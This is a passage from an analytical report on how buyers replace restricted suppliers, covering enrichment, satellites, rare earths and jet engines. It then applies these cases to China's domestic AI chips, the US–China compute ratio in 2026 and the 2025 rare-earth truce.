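Foreign buyers had started looking for alternatives before 1974. The Soviet Union began signing contracts with western European utilities in 1970. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded the enrichment company Urenco in the same year, and France led the creation of another, Eurodif, in 1972. The closure came too late to cause these projects, but Neff and Jacoby argue that it damaged confidence in the United States and sped up commitments to its rivals. The 1973 oil embargo had a similar effect because it made European governments more anxious about depending on foreign energy.

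Urenco made its first commercial deliveries in 1976, and Eurodif was due to follow in 1979. Early that year, American contracts still covered about 90 percent of demand outside the centrally planned economies. By 1983, nine years after the American order book closed, non-communist countries other than the United States had enough capacity available to manage without American enrichment. They needed 11 million SWU a year, and foreign plants, including the Soviet capacity reserved for exports, could supply 14.8 million.

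### Why customers left a cheaper supplier

Some customers left even though they had to pay more elsewhere. In 1979 the United States charged $88.65 per separative work unit of uranium enrichment under its standard contract. Voigt put this at $20 to $30 below the European price, yet German utilities were ending their contracts. According to a Department of Energy letter (1979), one utility feared that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 would make it hard to know when an export licence would arrive. The utility had no complaint about quality or production schedules.

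The higher price was small compared with the loss from running out of fuel. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that used 100,000 SWU a year would pay an extra $2.5 million at a difference of $25 per SWU. Six months without fuel would cost about $61 million, assuming the reactor normally ran 70 percent of the time and its electricity was worth 2 cents a kilowatt-hour. Switching was therefore worthwhile if the owner thought the chance of such a stoppage was above about 4 percent a year. Many utilities held at least a year's supply of fuel, so only a long dispute would have shut their reactors down.

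But fear of licensing delays was only part of the explanation. Voigt accepted that the West German government had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco. The department had also lost contracts because German and Spanish companies had cancelled or delayed their reactors.

Price became more important in the 1980s. In March 1981 the United States charged $110 per SWU and Eurodif about $180. By August 1982 the American price had risen to $139 and Eurodif's had fallen to about $100. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth attribute the reversal partly to a 30 percent fall in the franc against the dollar and partly to French subsidies. American law required the government to recover its full costs, so it could not simply match Eurodif's price.

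*Information on DOE's Costing and Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1984), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, puts the American share of the foreign market at about 35 percent, down from 100 percent in the mid-1970s. Mahrenholz and Quasebarth's figure from a year earlier was just under 60 percent, so the two figures were probably calculated differently. GAO estimates that the US enrichment programme had lost about $5 billion in sales since 1979. About 70 percent of that loss came from customers moving to foreign suppliers, and most of the rest came from utilities buying surplus fuel from one another.

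The United States found it much harder to win customers back. It began taking orders again in 1978 on more flexible terms, but by 1983 it had gained only three new contracts, all for planned reactors in Egypt. It had also lost some of the influence that its low prices were supposed to secure. In the mid-1970s France and West Germany were offering other countries fuel-processing technology that the United States refused to export. Today even American reactors depend on foreign enrichment. Foreign suppliers provided 77 percent of the enrichment their owners bought in 2025, including 26 percent from Russia, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration.

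### Commercial satellites

In 1999 the United States moved commercial satellites and their parts from the Commerce Department's export controls to the State Department's stricter rules for weapons, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). A congressional committee had concluded that American satellite makers had harmed national security by passing technical data to China. After the move, a single controlled American component could bring a whole European satellite under US rules and keep it off China's cheap Long March rockets. Customers had little reason to expect the rules to last, because responsibility for satellites had already moved between the two departments in the 1990s, as The Space Review recounts.

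European companies already knew how to build complete satellites, so they only had to replace the American parts. In the early 2000s the French company Alcatel announced a satellite with no American parts, which it called "ITAR-free". According to The Space Review, Alcatel's share of the market rose from around 10 percent in 1998 to over 20 percent in 2004. But the replacement was incomplete. Some of these satellites turned out to contain controlled American parts that a US supplier had misclassified, and Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) still described European component makers as preparing to take business from American ones.

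How much the United States lost is uncertain, because the published figures don't agree even about the years before the change.

| Source | US share before | US share after |
|---|---|---|
| Via Satellite (2000) | 75 percent of commercial geostationary contracts, 1995 to 1999 | 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000 |
| Los Angeles Times | About 75 percent in 1999 | 45 percent in 2000 |
| CSIS | 63 percent of manufacturing, 1996 to 1998 | 41 percent, 2002 to 2005 |

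The Via Satellite (2000) figures come from an industry opinion piece. The study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* blames export controls for most of the decline. But a fall of 30 points or more in a single year came too soon for anyone to have designed a satellite without American parts. Buyers may have turned to existing European models, and some of the fall was probably chance. In a year with 25 satellite orders, each order accounts for 4 percentage points. The Space Review attributes only three to six lost contracts outside China to the rules over several years.

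The longer decline to 41 percent is better evidence that something had changed. Lind and Mastanduno blame the controls, but CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* questions whether export rules were responsible. Global satellite sales were already shrinking in 1999, and an earlier CSIS report emphasises the growth of commercial services and new competitors. The Space Review estimates that ITAR had cost American manufacturers $2.5 billion to $6 billion by the mid-2000s, including lost sales to China. The range is wide because it is hard to identify orders that were never placed.

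American officials eventually agreed that the rules were too broad. In May 2011 the State and Defense Departments found that most commercial communications satellites could return to Commerce Department control without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). The two departments then sent Congress a full report, *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). The government moved most commercial satellites back to Commerce control in 2014 but kept the ban on exports to China. Correcting the policy took fifteen years, far longer than Alcatel needed to bring out its first ITAR-free satellite.

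### Rare earths

In 2010 China mined nearly all of the world's rare earths, a group of seventeen metals used in strong magnets, catalysts and electronics. That year it imposed quotas that cut its exports by 40 percent, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Digging Deeper* (2019).

Analysts still disagree about why China restricted rare earth exports. In September 2010, Japan detained a Chinese trawler that had collided with two of its coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Many people thought China restricted the exports in retaliation, and IUPUI's *Providing for the Common Defense* describes an embargo on Japan that lasted nearly two months. The Foreign Policy Research Institute thinks China probably had reasons for its export quotas well before the collision. *Gray Gold* (Collins and Erickson, 2010) argued that China mainly wanted to support its own manufacturers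 and attract foreign technology. The motive mattered less to Japanese magnet makers than their dependence on one country for almost all of their raw material.

Rare earth prices had risen many times over by the middle of 2011, which encouraged new supply. The Australian company Lynas opened a mine at Mount Weld, and the American company Molycorp restarted one at Mountain Pass in California. Users also economised. Oil refiners, for example, put less lanthanum in their catalysts, and magnet makers found ways to use less dysprosium. Gholz adds in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* that China had trouble administering its restrictions.

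Prices then collapsed, which hurt the new mines. China ended the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and Molycorp went bankrupt the same year. Lynas survived, partly because a Japanese trading company and a government agency had financed it in 2011 in return for long-term supply.

Mining the ore was also easier than processing it. Rare earths occur together and are chemically almost identical, so a plant has to pass them through hundreds of stages to separate them. Other factories then turn the separated oxides into metals and magnets. IUPUI reports that 80 percent of American rare-earth imports came from China between 2014 and 2017, and that other countries shipped the rest after China had processed it.

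During the crisis, GAO warned that rebuilding an American rare earth supply chain could take up to 15 years. Gizmodo's *How China's Rare Earth Weapon Went From Boom to Bust* quoted this four years later as an example of exaggerated alarm. The shortage had ended by then, and China had lost some of its share of mining. But the United States still depended on Chinese processing, which was harder to replace, so China could restrict rare earths again after 2023.

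### Jet engines

With fighter engines, the buyer was China itself. Western governments stopped selling it weapons after the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989. Russia sold it complete engines from the 1990s but shared much less of the knowledge needed to make them.

Turbine blades are the hardest parts to copy because they spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. To make them survive, manufacturers cast each blade as a single crystal, run cooling air through narrow channels inside it and coat the surface with ceramic. An engineer who cuts a blade open can measure its shape and identify the alloy, but can't tell how the factory controlled the furnace or which small flaws will grow into cracks after a thousand hours. CSIS's *Powering Proliferation* notes that engine-making countries built up this expertise over decades.

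China was slow to produce a foreign engine even with a licence and the original drawings. It bought the right to make the British Rolls-Royce Spey in 1975, but its own version did not enter regular production until the early 2000s, partly because China chose to let the project lapse for years.

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become much harder to copy as the technology has grown more complex. Before the First World War, Germany could build a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*. A modern engine allows far less error. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) says that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter. If that were the risk on each flight, a fleet making 40,000 flights a year would have about 40 engine failures, each of which could destroy an aircraft.

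By 2021 China was flying its J-20 stealth fighter with a version of the WS-10, an engine its designers had worked on since the 1980s. Western manufacturers lost almost no business, because their governments had already barred them from selling to the Chinese military. Russia, which had been selling China complete engines, gradually lost a customer. Those sales had probably slowed the Chinese effort, since they let the air force keep flying while the domestic engine remained unreliable.

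### What made replacement faster or slower

| Case | Start of the restriction | First alternatives | How far buyers had replaced the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 1974 | Soviet sales from 1970, Urenco from 1976 | Foreign capacity exceeded foreign demand by 1983 |
| Satellites | 1999 | Existing European makers | Mostly free of US parts within about five years, never completely |
| Rare earths | 2010 | New mines within two or three years | Still dependent on Chinese processing in 2017 |
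| Fighter engines | 1989 | Russian engines in the 1990s | Domestic engines in China's best fighter after about thirty years |

These times can't be averaged into a forecast for chips, so the differences between the cases are more useful. Four cases are too few, and they are well known because buyers either replaced the supply impressively or failed to. The answer also depends on the starting date. Replacing American enrichment took nine years from when the order book closed, but thirteen from when Urenco was founded.

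Buyers switched fastest when a rival supplier already existed. Urenco and Eurodif were founded before the United States stopped taking new orders for uranium enrichment, and Europe already had satellite manufacturers. In such cases, a restriction mainly sends customers and money to companies that might otherwise have stayed small. A supplier with no capable rival can make many more mistakes without losing its buyers.

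A guaranteed market helped rivals survive until they could compete on price. Eurodif's member countries committed in advance to take its output. Italy was entitled to a quarter of it, enough for 23,000 megawatts of reactors, although it expected to have at most 4,000 megawatts in the early to mid-1980s. The commitments were wasteful, but they got the plant built. Molycorp had no comparable protection when rare-earth prices fell. Chinese chipmakers have some protection because Beijing has kept most of the approved H200s out of China.

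Lower prices from the original supplier can therefore delay replacement, if buyers are free to accept them. They worked well for China after 2011, when most manufacturers cared more about cost than about where their magnets came from. The United States had little success with them in 1979, when European governments had decided that they wanted their own enrichment. By then, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff paper had reported that Europeans saw American requirements as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

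Knowledge moved much more easily in some industries than in others. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, learned to build uranium centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union. In the late 1950s he took the design to the West, where it became the basis for Urenco's machines. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan took Urenco's designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, which used them to enrich uranium for weapons. One well-informed person could carry most of what another country needed to start. Nobody has transferred fighter engine technology this way, because the knowledge is spread across thousands of people in many factories.

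Advanced chipmaking resembles engine-making in this respect, but defects are easier to tolerate. A chip factory can test its output, discard half and sell the rest, whereas an engine maker can't wait until flight to discover its mistakes. A country with poor manufacturing can therefore still produce useful chips if it is willing to pay for the waste. But price matters more to chip buyers than it did to reactor owners. Enrichment made up less than 5 percent of the price of American electricity, so a utility could easily pay extra for a more secure supply. Chips are one of an AI developer's largest expenses, and few companies would choose worse or more expensive ones unless their government pushed them to.

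## China's domestic chips and what limits them

Beijing pushes its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the market has shifted substantially toward them. According to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026), Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments there fell by 44 percent to 678,000. A year earlier, Nvidia had outsold Huawei by about four to one. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head now has 7 percent of the market, and Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon have 3 to 5 percent each.

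How long this growth can continue depends on the factories, the memory supply and the software behind these chips.

### Design and fabrication

Chinese companies come closest to their American rivals in design. Huawei has developed 11 chips around its own technology for linking processors, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The weak point is the software that engineers use to lay out and test a chip before a factory makes it. According to CSIS, this software is harder to replace than Android was when Huawei built HarmonyOS for its phones after the United States restricted its use of Android in 2019. Huawei could build HarmonyOS on open-source code, but design software has to be written almost from scratch and needs decades of data on how factory processes behave.

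Fabrication is a tighter limit. SMIC can't buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints fine patterns by exposing each layer several times with older deep ultraviolet machines. Rhodium Group notes that TSMC and Samsung also briefly made 7-nanometre (7nm) chips this way. TSMC has since moved to 5nm, then 3nm, and then 2nm.

Every extra exposure is another chance to ruin a chip. If fatal defects fall at random across a silicon wafer, the share of chips that work is

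yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area in square centimetres and D is the number of defects per square centimetre. Early in 2025, Rhodium Group relayed a *Financial Times* report that the yield on Huawei's Ascend AI chips had risen from 20 to 40 percent. For a chip of 6.5 square centimetres, about the size of Huawei's, that means cutting defects from 0.25 to 0.14 per square centimetre. A phone chip of one square centimetre would have gone from 78 to 87 percent on the same production line. Large AI chips therefore suffer most from SMIC's lack of EUV machines.

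About 80 chips of this size fit on a wafer, so a 40 percent yield gives 32 good ones. Huawei's Ascend 910C joins two of them in one package, which makes 16 finished processors per wafer. At that rate, 600,000 processors would take 37,500 wafers, compared with 75,000 at the old yield of 20 percent. Doubling the yield raised output as much as doubling the number of machines would have. But even a perfect yield would multiply SMIC's current output by only 2.5, so sustained growth requires more machines.

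SMIC has little capacity to spare. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. That figure covers all of SMIC's products, most of which use older processes. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) reports that 15 chip companies are competing for the 7nm lines, so those lines are probably under more strain. Liang and Li consider this capacity a more immediate limit than chip design. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

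A Chinese EUV machine would remove much of this limit. In 2025, CSIS relayed claims that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed for volume production by 2027. ASML's history suggests a much longer wait. It shipped its first EUV prototypes in 2006, but the first chips mass-produced with these machines did not go on sale until 2019. China may go faster because it knows the method works, but it has to replace ASML's specialised suppliers.

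### Memory and packaging

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. To generate each token (a word or part of a word), the processor has to read the model's active parameters from this memory. An H200 can read 4,800 gigabytes per second, so if a model has 100 gigabytes of active parameters, the chip can produce at most 48 tokens per second for a single user, however fast it calculates. The 910C reads about 3,200 gigabytes per second, which limits it to about 32. Serving many users at once spreads each read across many replies, but slow memory still leaves much of the processor idle.

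In early 2025, Huawei's Ascend chips depended entirely on memory from South Korea, according to Rhodium Group. Chinese companies had stockpiled this memory before the American ban of December 2024. The stockpile runs down as a central bank's reserves do, unlike the sponsor's lead in compute. Doubling production halves the time the stockpile lasts, and Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled.

Once stockpiled memory runs out, chip output depends on how much memory Chinese factories can make. The main Chinese producer is CXMT, which BIS left off the Entity List in December 2024 at the request of allied governments. But BIS listed other memory suppliers connected to Huawei and tightened its limits on equipment for advanced memory factories. Huawei has also developed its own memory, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei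 publishes neither its memory output nor the size of its stockpile, so outsiders can't tell when memory will become a tighter limit than SMIC's 7nm lines.

Packaging, the step that joins processors and memory, can waste good parts. A 910C package holds two processor chips and eight stacks of memory. If a factory attaches each of these ten parts correctly 99 percent of the time, 90 percent of the packages work. At 97 percent, only 74 percent work. Each failure may destroy scarce memory along with the processors. Chinese companies have long experience with simpler packaging, which makes this an easier problem than lithography.

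### Software and large clusters

Huawei partly makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them. It has shipped more than 1,000 "supernodes", systems in which many chips work on one task, to over 370 customers, and says that its largest systems can connect a million processors. The chips have to exchange data quickly enough that they don't sit idle, and the customer pays for more electricity, cooling and repairs for the same work.

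Programmers also have to adapt their code. Huawei says 5,270 developers use its AI chip platform each month. Nvidia has millions of registered developers, though registering is a much lower bar than monthly use. Adapting code is less of a problem for inference, which means running a finished model, because a company can do it once and then use the same code for months. Training is harder because the code changes constantly and a fault in one chip can interrupt thousands of others.

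Li reported in July 2026 that domestic suppliers had passed half of China's AI chip market, although developers still preferred Nvidia for their most demanding training runs (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

### From counting chips to measuring compute

In mid-2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. CEPA, a Washington think tank, compares this with Huawei's target of 600,000 910Cs for 2026. According to IDC, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 chips in the first half of 2025 alone, so Kessler's estimate looks much too low. CSIS had projected 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025 together.

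These numbers measure different things. Kessler estimated production of advanced chips, while IDC counts shipments, which can include older models and chips from stock. Some of that stock was not Chinese-made. In 2024 TSMC found that processors it had made for another Chinese customer had ended up in Huawei's Ascend products, and it stopped supplying that customer. The count of 910Cs also doubles if an analyst treats each one as two chips. For these reasons, and because Huawei's 2026 target covered a single model, IDC's 572,000 doesn't prove that Huawei nearly met the target in six months.

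Performance varies even more than the counts do. On paper, a 910C does about 80 percent as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) estimates 60 to 70 percent in practice for running language models. An older 910B has roughly half the power of a 910C. The other Chinese chips are mostly weaker, and the table assumes that they perform at 20 to 40 percent of an H100. It also assumes that the chips Nvidia sold in China were about as powerful as the H20, which is reasonable for this period because Kessler told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026).

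| Supplier | Chips shipped in China, January to June 2026 | Assumed power of each (H100 = 1) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 572,000 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 230,000 to 460,000 |
| T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon | About 380,000 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 76,000 to 152,000 |
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 0.15 | About 100,000 |

Huawei therefore sold fewer chips than Nvidia in China but probably two to five times as much computing power. This could explain the claim by Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, that Ascend outsells Nvidia there (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026, citing The Register). The comparison is less favourable to Huawei for inference, where the H20's fast memory matters more.

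Outside China, by contrast, Nvidia sells far more computing power than Huawei produces. If 80 percent of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in quarterly revenue comes from chips that cost $45,000 each and do the work of 2.5 H100s, Nvidia sells about 5 million H100-equivalents a quarter. Huawei's quarterly output is 2 to 5 percent of that, consistent with Epoch AI's forecast of less than 4 percent for 2026.

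Huawei has announced two new chips for 2027. The Ascend 960DT, for training, is due in the first quarter, nine months earlier than planned, and the 960PR is due in the third. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that each is about twice as powerful as its predecessor. Going by the roadmap Huawei published in 2025, each would have a total processing performance of about 16,000, almost the same as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. If Huawei could make as many of these chips as it now makes of the 950 series, it would get twice as much computing power from that line. But more powerful chips usually need more silicon and memory, so Huawei may not be able to make as many.

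### What Beijing lets companies buy

Chinese companies would have bought more American chips if their government had let them. Nvidia shipped them about 1.2 million chips over six months in early 2025. After the US government allowed H20 sales to resume that summer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and officials urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia denied that the H20 had back doors, but it sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

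Beijing was somewhat less restrictive with the H200. In July 2026 officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they explained how many they needed and why. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that the total might be below 200,000. AsiaOne adds that officials meant the chips for training and wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 by August. Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) saw the policy as temporary relief for a shortage of training chips.

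*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes a further condition, that each company must keep most of the chips Washington has licensed for it outside the mainland. But BIS's default is to deny licences for Chinese data centres abroad. Hong Kong is outside the mainland yet counts as part of China under American export rules, which may be one reason so many H200s ended up there.

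The unofficial price shows how much demand these limits leave unmet. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s. That was three times the price a year earlier and more than twice what the same server costs elsewhere. Buyers would not pay this if Huawei's chips could easily do the same work. The high price also rewards smugglers, so Beijing's import policy makes American controls harder to enforce.

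The policy guarantees Chinese chipmakers customers for inference, the work their chips do best, but it makes training slower or more expensive for Chinese AI developers. Beijing can adjust this balance as it learns how good the domestic chips are, so its purchases are a useful sign of what it thinks of them. If officials begin to refuse H200s for training as well, they probably think Huawei can supply enough good training chips.

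### Whether the controls caused the progress

Critics of the controls argue that the United States created its own competitor. The best evidence for this is the growth in Chinese chip companies' revenue. SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 percent of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-owned *Global Times*. A foundry that can fill its lines and raise its prices can also pay for new equipment. Smaller designers have gained too. Biren's revenue rose almost 2,000 percent to $184 million in the first half of 2026, though from less than $10 million, according to Hart.

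Chip controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to debug products they would otherwise have ignored. Buyers who can get an H100 have little patience with unreliable software, but once they have to use Ascend, they find its faults and share the work of fixing them. Meanwhile, state money helps cover the losses from low yields.

China wanted its own chips long before the United States imposed its first China-wide controls on AI chips in October 2022. The Chinese government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its *Made in China 2025* plan a year later. An outside laboratory identified 7nm chips from SMIC in July 2022, three months before the controls, so they can't explain that breakthrough. Earlier American restrictions on Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020 may have contributed.

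Controls have also held the industry back. TSMC made Huawei's first Ascend 910 in 2019 on a 7nm-class process. If Washington had not cut Huawei off in 2020, TSMC would probably now be making Huawei's chips at 3nm, in larger numbers and with far fewer defects. American pressure moved production from Taiwan to China, which made the Chinese supply more secure but much worse. Beijing has succeeded in raising the share of chips made in China, but with a large loss of total compute.

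Export controls on chips increase demand for Chinese ones, while controls on equipment limit how many SMIC can make. As long as SMIC's 7nm lines are full, extra demand mainly raises prices. Selling China more H200s would do little to reduce Chinese output this year, because Huawei would still sell every chip it could make. Those sales could reduce output later if lower profits led SMIC and its suppliers to invest less.

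ASML and Tokyo Electron have used a similar argument against stopping repairs in Chinese factories. According to Rhodium Group, the companies believe that engineers trained on their machines would quickly take over the repairs and that Chinese toolmakers would gain business. This is plausible for routine maintenance, but less so for lithography parts that only ASML's suppliers make. Rhodium Group adds that American officials had come to accept that the policy would speed up Chinese self-reliance.

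Chinese commentators quoted in *Global Times* call the shift to domestic chips "irreversible", whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. The newspaper has a political reason to print that, but if it is true, it undermines both the claim that this year's controls are driving the shift and the claim that selling H200s would stop it. Most likely, Beijing and Huawei would have pursued their own chips anyway, the controls made them do so several years sooner, and the equipment controls have kept the result small.

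### The compute ratio at the end of 2026

Including these shipments gives a more complete estimate of the compute ratio than counting chips by location. The table starts with the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had from legal purchases and its own factories at the end of 2025, then adds Chinese output for all of 2026 at the first-half rate. The middle figure for smuggling is Epoch AI's median plus the 2026 trade through Malaysia and Indonesia. SemiAnalysis's estimate of that trade implies roughly 220,000 chips, which the table counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents each.

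| Millions of H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and own output through 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Chinese output in 2026 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Nvidia's legal sales in 2026 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Smuggled chips, all years | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Rented chips | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| **China's total** | **2.7** | **4.0** | **5.9** |
| **American total** | **35** | **29** | **25** |
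| **Compute ratio** | **0.08** | **0.14** | **0.24** |

The American total assumes that the United States had 72 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and then roughly doubled its stock. The high figure for Nvidia's sales assumes that the three million graphics cards Chinese companies ordered all arrived by December and are about as powerful as H20s. The table doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Its low and high columns each combine several errors in the same direction, so the true ratio is probably closer to the middle.

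The same method gives a ratio of about 0.16 for the end of 2025. China's compute grew about 1.8-fold in 2026, and Chinese factories supplied half of the increase, but American compute grew slightly faster. The fall from 0.16 to 0.14 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it suggests that China was not catching up in 2026, despite Huawei's rapid growth.

The next table puts these ratios into the margin formula, again with the controls losing their purpose at a ratio (q*) of 0.5.

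| Growth per year | Ratio now 0.08 | Ratio now 0.14 | Ratio now 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China 1.8-fold, United States 2-fold | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| China 1.8-fold, United States 1.6-fold | 15.6 years | 10.8 years | 6.2 years |
| China 2-fold, United States 1.4-fold | 5.1 years | 3.6 years | 2.1 years |

American growth matters as much as Chinese growth. A slump in AI investment that slowed American growth from 2-fold to 1.4-fold could end the margin within a few years, even if SMIC made no unusual progress. Lowering q* from 0.5 to 0.3 cuts the 10.8 years in the middle of the table to 6.5. By comparison, if Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, the ratio would rise from 0.14 to 0.16 and the United States would lose about one year.

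Chinese factories alone would need longer to catch up. Their 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026 were about 6 percent of what the United States added. If Chinese output doubled every year while American additions grew by half each year, Chinese output would reach half the American rate in about seven years. If American additions stopped growing, it would take three. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in the past year, but better yields and stockpiled memory probably accounted for part of that. Repeating that growth every year would require SMIC to add many more 7nm production lines and CXMT or Huawei to make far more high-bandwidth memory.

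## Retaliation and the rare-earth truce

Chinese factories will need years to replace the chips the United States withholds, but China can weaken the controls much sooner by retaliating against the United States. In 2025, it used its dominance of rare-earth processing, which carmakers and arms makers depend on for magnets, to win a truce in which both governments suspended some of their newest export controls.

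### How retaliation changes the sponsor's choice

Suppose a new control is worth v to the sponsor after ordinary costs such as lost sales and enforcement. If the target responds by cutting off something the sponsor needs, the sponsor loses R. It puts the chance of that response at p, so it imposes the control only if

v > p × R

With invented values of 3 for v and 10 for R, a 30 percent chance of retaliation is enough to stop it. So even a doubtful threat can work if the damage would be large.

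The damage is large when an input is cheap but essential. A carmaker that can't get $100 worth of magnets can't finish a $40,000 car, while the magnet supplier loses only a $100 sale. The supplier's bigger losses come later, when customers find other sources or the sponsor retaliates.

Because of those costs, a target may not carry out its threat, which makes its next threat less credible. If the sponsor lowers p from 40 to 20 percent after an empty threat, its expected loss from retaliation falls from 4 to 2. It would then keep a control worth 3, which it would have dropped before.

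### China's hold on rare earths

China mines more than 60 percent of the world's rare earths and has 90 percent of the processing capacity, according to Natalucci and Rebucci. Other countries often send their ore to China for processing, so Chinese customs officials can restrict the world's supply at their own border. China also dominates the supply of gallium and germanium, which manufacturers use in radio-frequency chips and power electronics.

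The American defence industry is the most exposed because it has no short-term domestic substitute for Chinese magnets. Natalucci and Rebucci accept that a rare-earth embargo would do little direct harm to the companies behind America's lead in chips. The pressure comes from other industries. Carmakers, for example, have no particular reason to care who buys Nvidia's processors unless retaliation for a chip rule could stop their assembly lines.

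Beijing began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023, then extended its controls to graphite, rare-earth extraction technology and materials for magnets. It tightened them in December 2024, a day after Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory. According to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), Beijing barred most exports to the United States of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials with both civilian and military uses, and began checking graphite buyers more strictly.

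China can also put pressure on America's allies. In October 2026 its commerce ministry offered to keep easing rare-earth licences for Europe and asked European governments to help Chinese companies with export licences in return, according to Global Times' *China ready to continue facilitating review, approval of rare-earth export licenses* (2026). The same newspaper reported that Japan's imports of raw materials containing dysprosium, a rare earth used in heat-resistant magnets, fell 82 percent in the first half of the year. In the supplier game, such pressure lowers what an ally gains by cooperating, just as a longer list of restricted goods does.

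### From the April licences to the Busan truce

The 2025 confrontation began over tariffs. On 2 April President Trump announced an extra 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, which brought the total he had added that year to 54 percent. Two days later China matched the 34 percent and began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. Within two weeks the new American tariffs had reached 145 percent.

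The licences soon hurt manufacturers. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week in May because it lacked magnets. Talks in Geneva, London and Stockholm brought the tariffs down, and Washington also made concessions on technology, easing restrictions on chip design software that it had imposed only in May and allowing sales of the H20. Natalucci and Rebucci note that China kept the April licences in force throughout, and that American manufacturers still had trouble getting supplies.

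On 29 September BIS issued the Affiliates Rule. According to the Federal Register notice, the rule extends Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, directly or through other companies. BIS adds the stakes together, so if one listed company owns 30 percent of a business and another owns 20 percent, the business is covered. This closes the loophole that had let companies such as Huawei keep buying American technology through unlisted subsidiaries.

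Ten days later, on 9 October, China's commerce ministry announced its most comprehensive export controls so far. Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026) lists six notices, which covered rare earths and the technology for processing them, superhard materials, and products and technology for lithium batteries. Some also applied to goods that foreign companies made with Chinese rare earths. A German company could therefore need Beijing's permission to ship a magnet containing Chinese dysprosium to Texas, much as a Taiwanese company needs Washington's permission to ship a chip to Shanghai. Chinese officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports of rare earths used to make advanced chips.

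Natalucci and Rebucci call the package a direct response to the Affiliates Rule. It came ten days after the rule, which supports this, but eight of those days were a national holiday in China, so officials had probably written much of the package beforehand. BIS had also been preparing its rule for some time. Both governments seem to have had measures ready and used them when the other side gave them a reason.

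Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, before most of the Chinese package took effect. China suspended the package until November 2026, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for the same period. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. The deal capped Trump's second-term tariffs on Chinese goods at about 20 percent and committed China to buying 25 million tons of American soybeans a year, according to AsiaOne's *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026).

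Neither side repealed its controls. The BIS notice that suspended the Affiliates Rule also scheduled its return for 10 November 2026 unless officials acted again. BIS estimated that the suspension would spare companies only 245 licence applications in a year. That figure leaves out sales that companies would have abandoned rather than apply for a licence, so it understates what China gained.

### The extensions and the Shenzhen meeting

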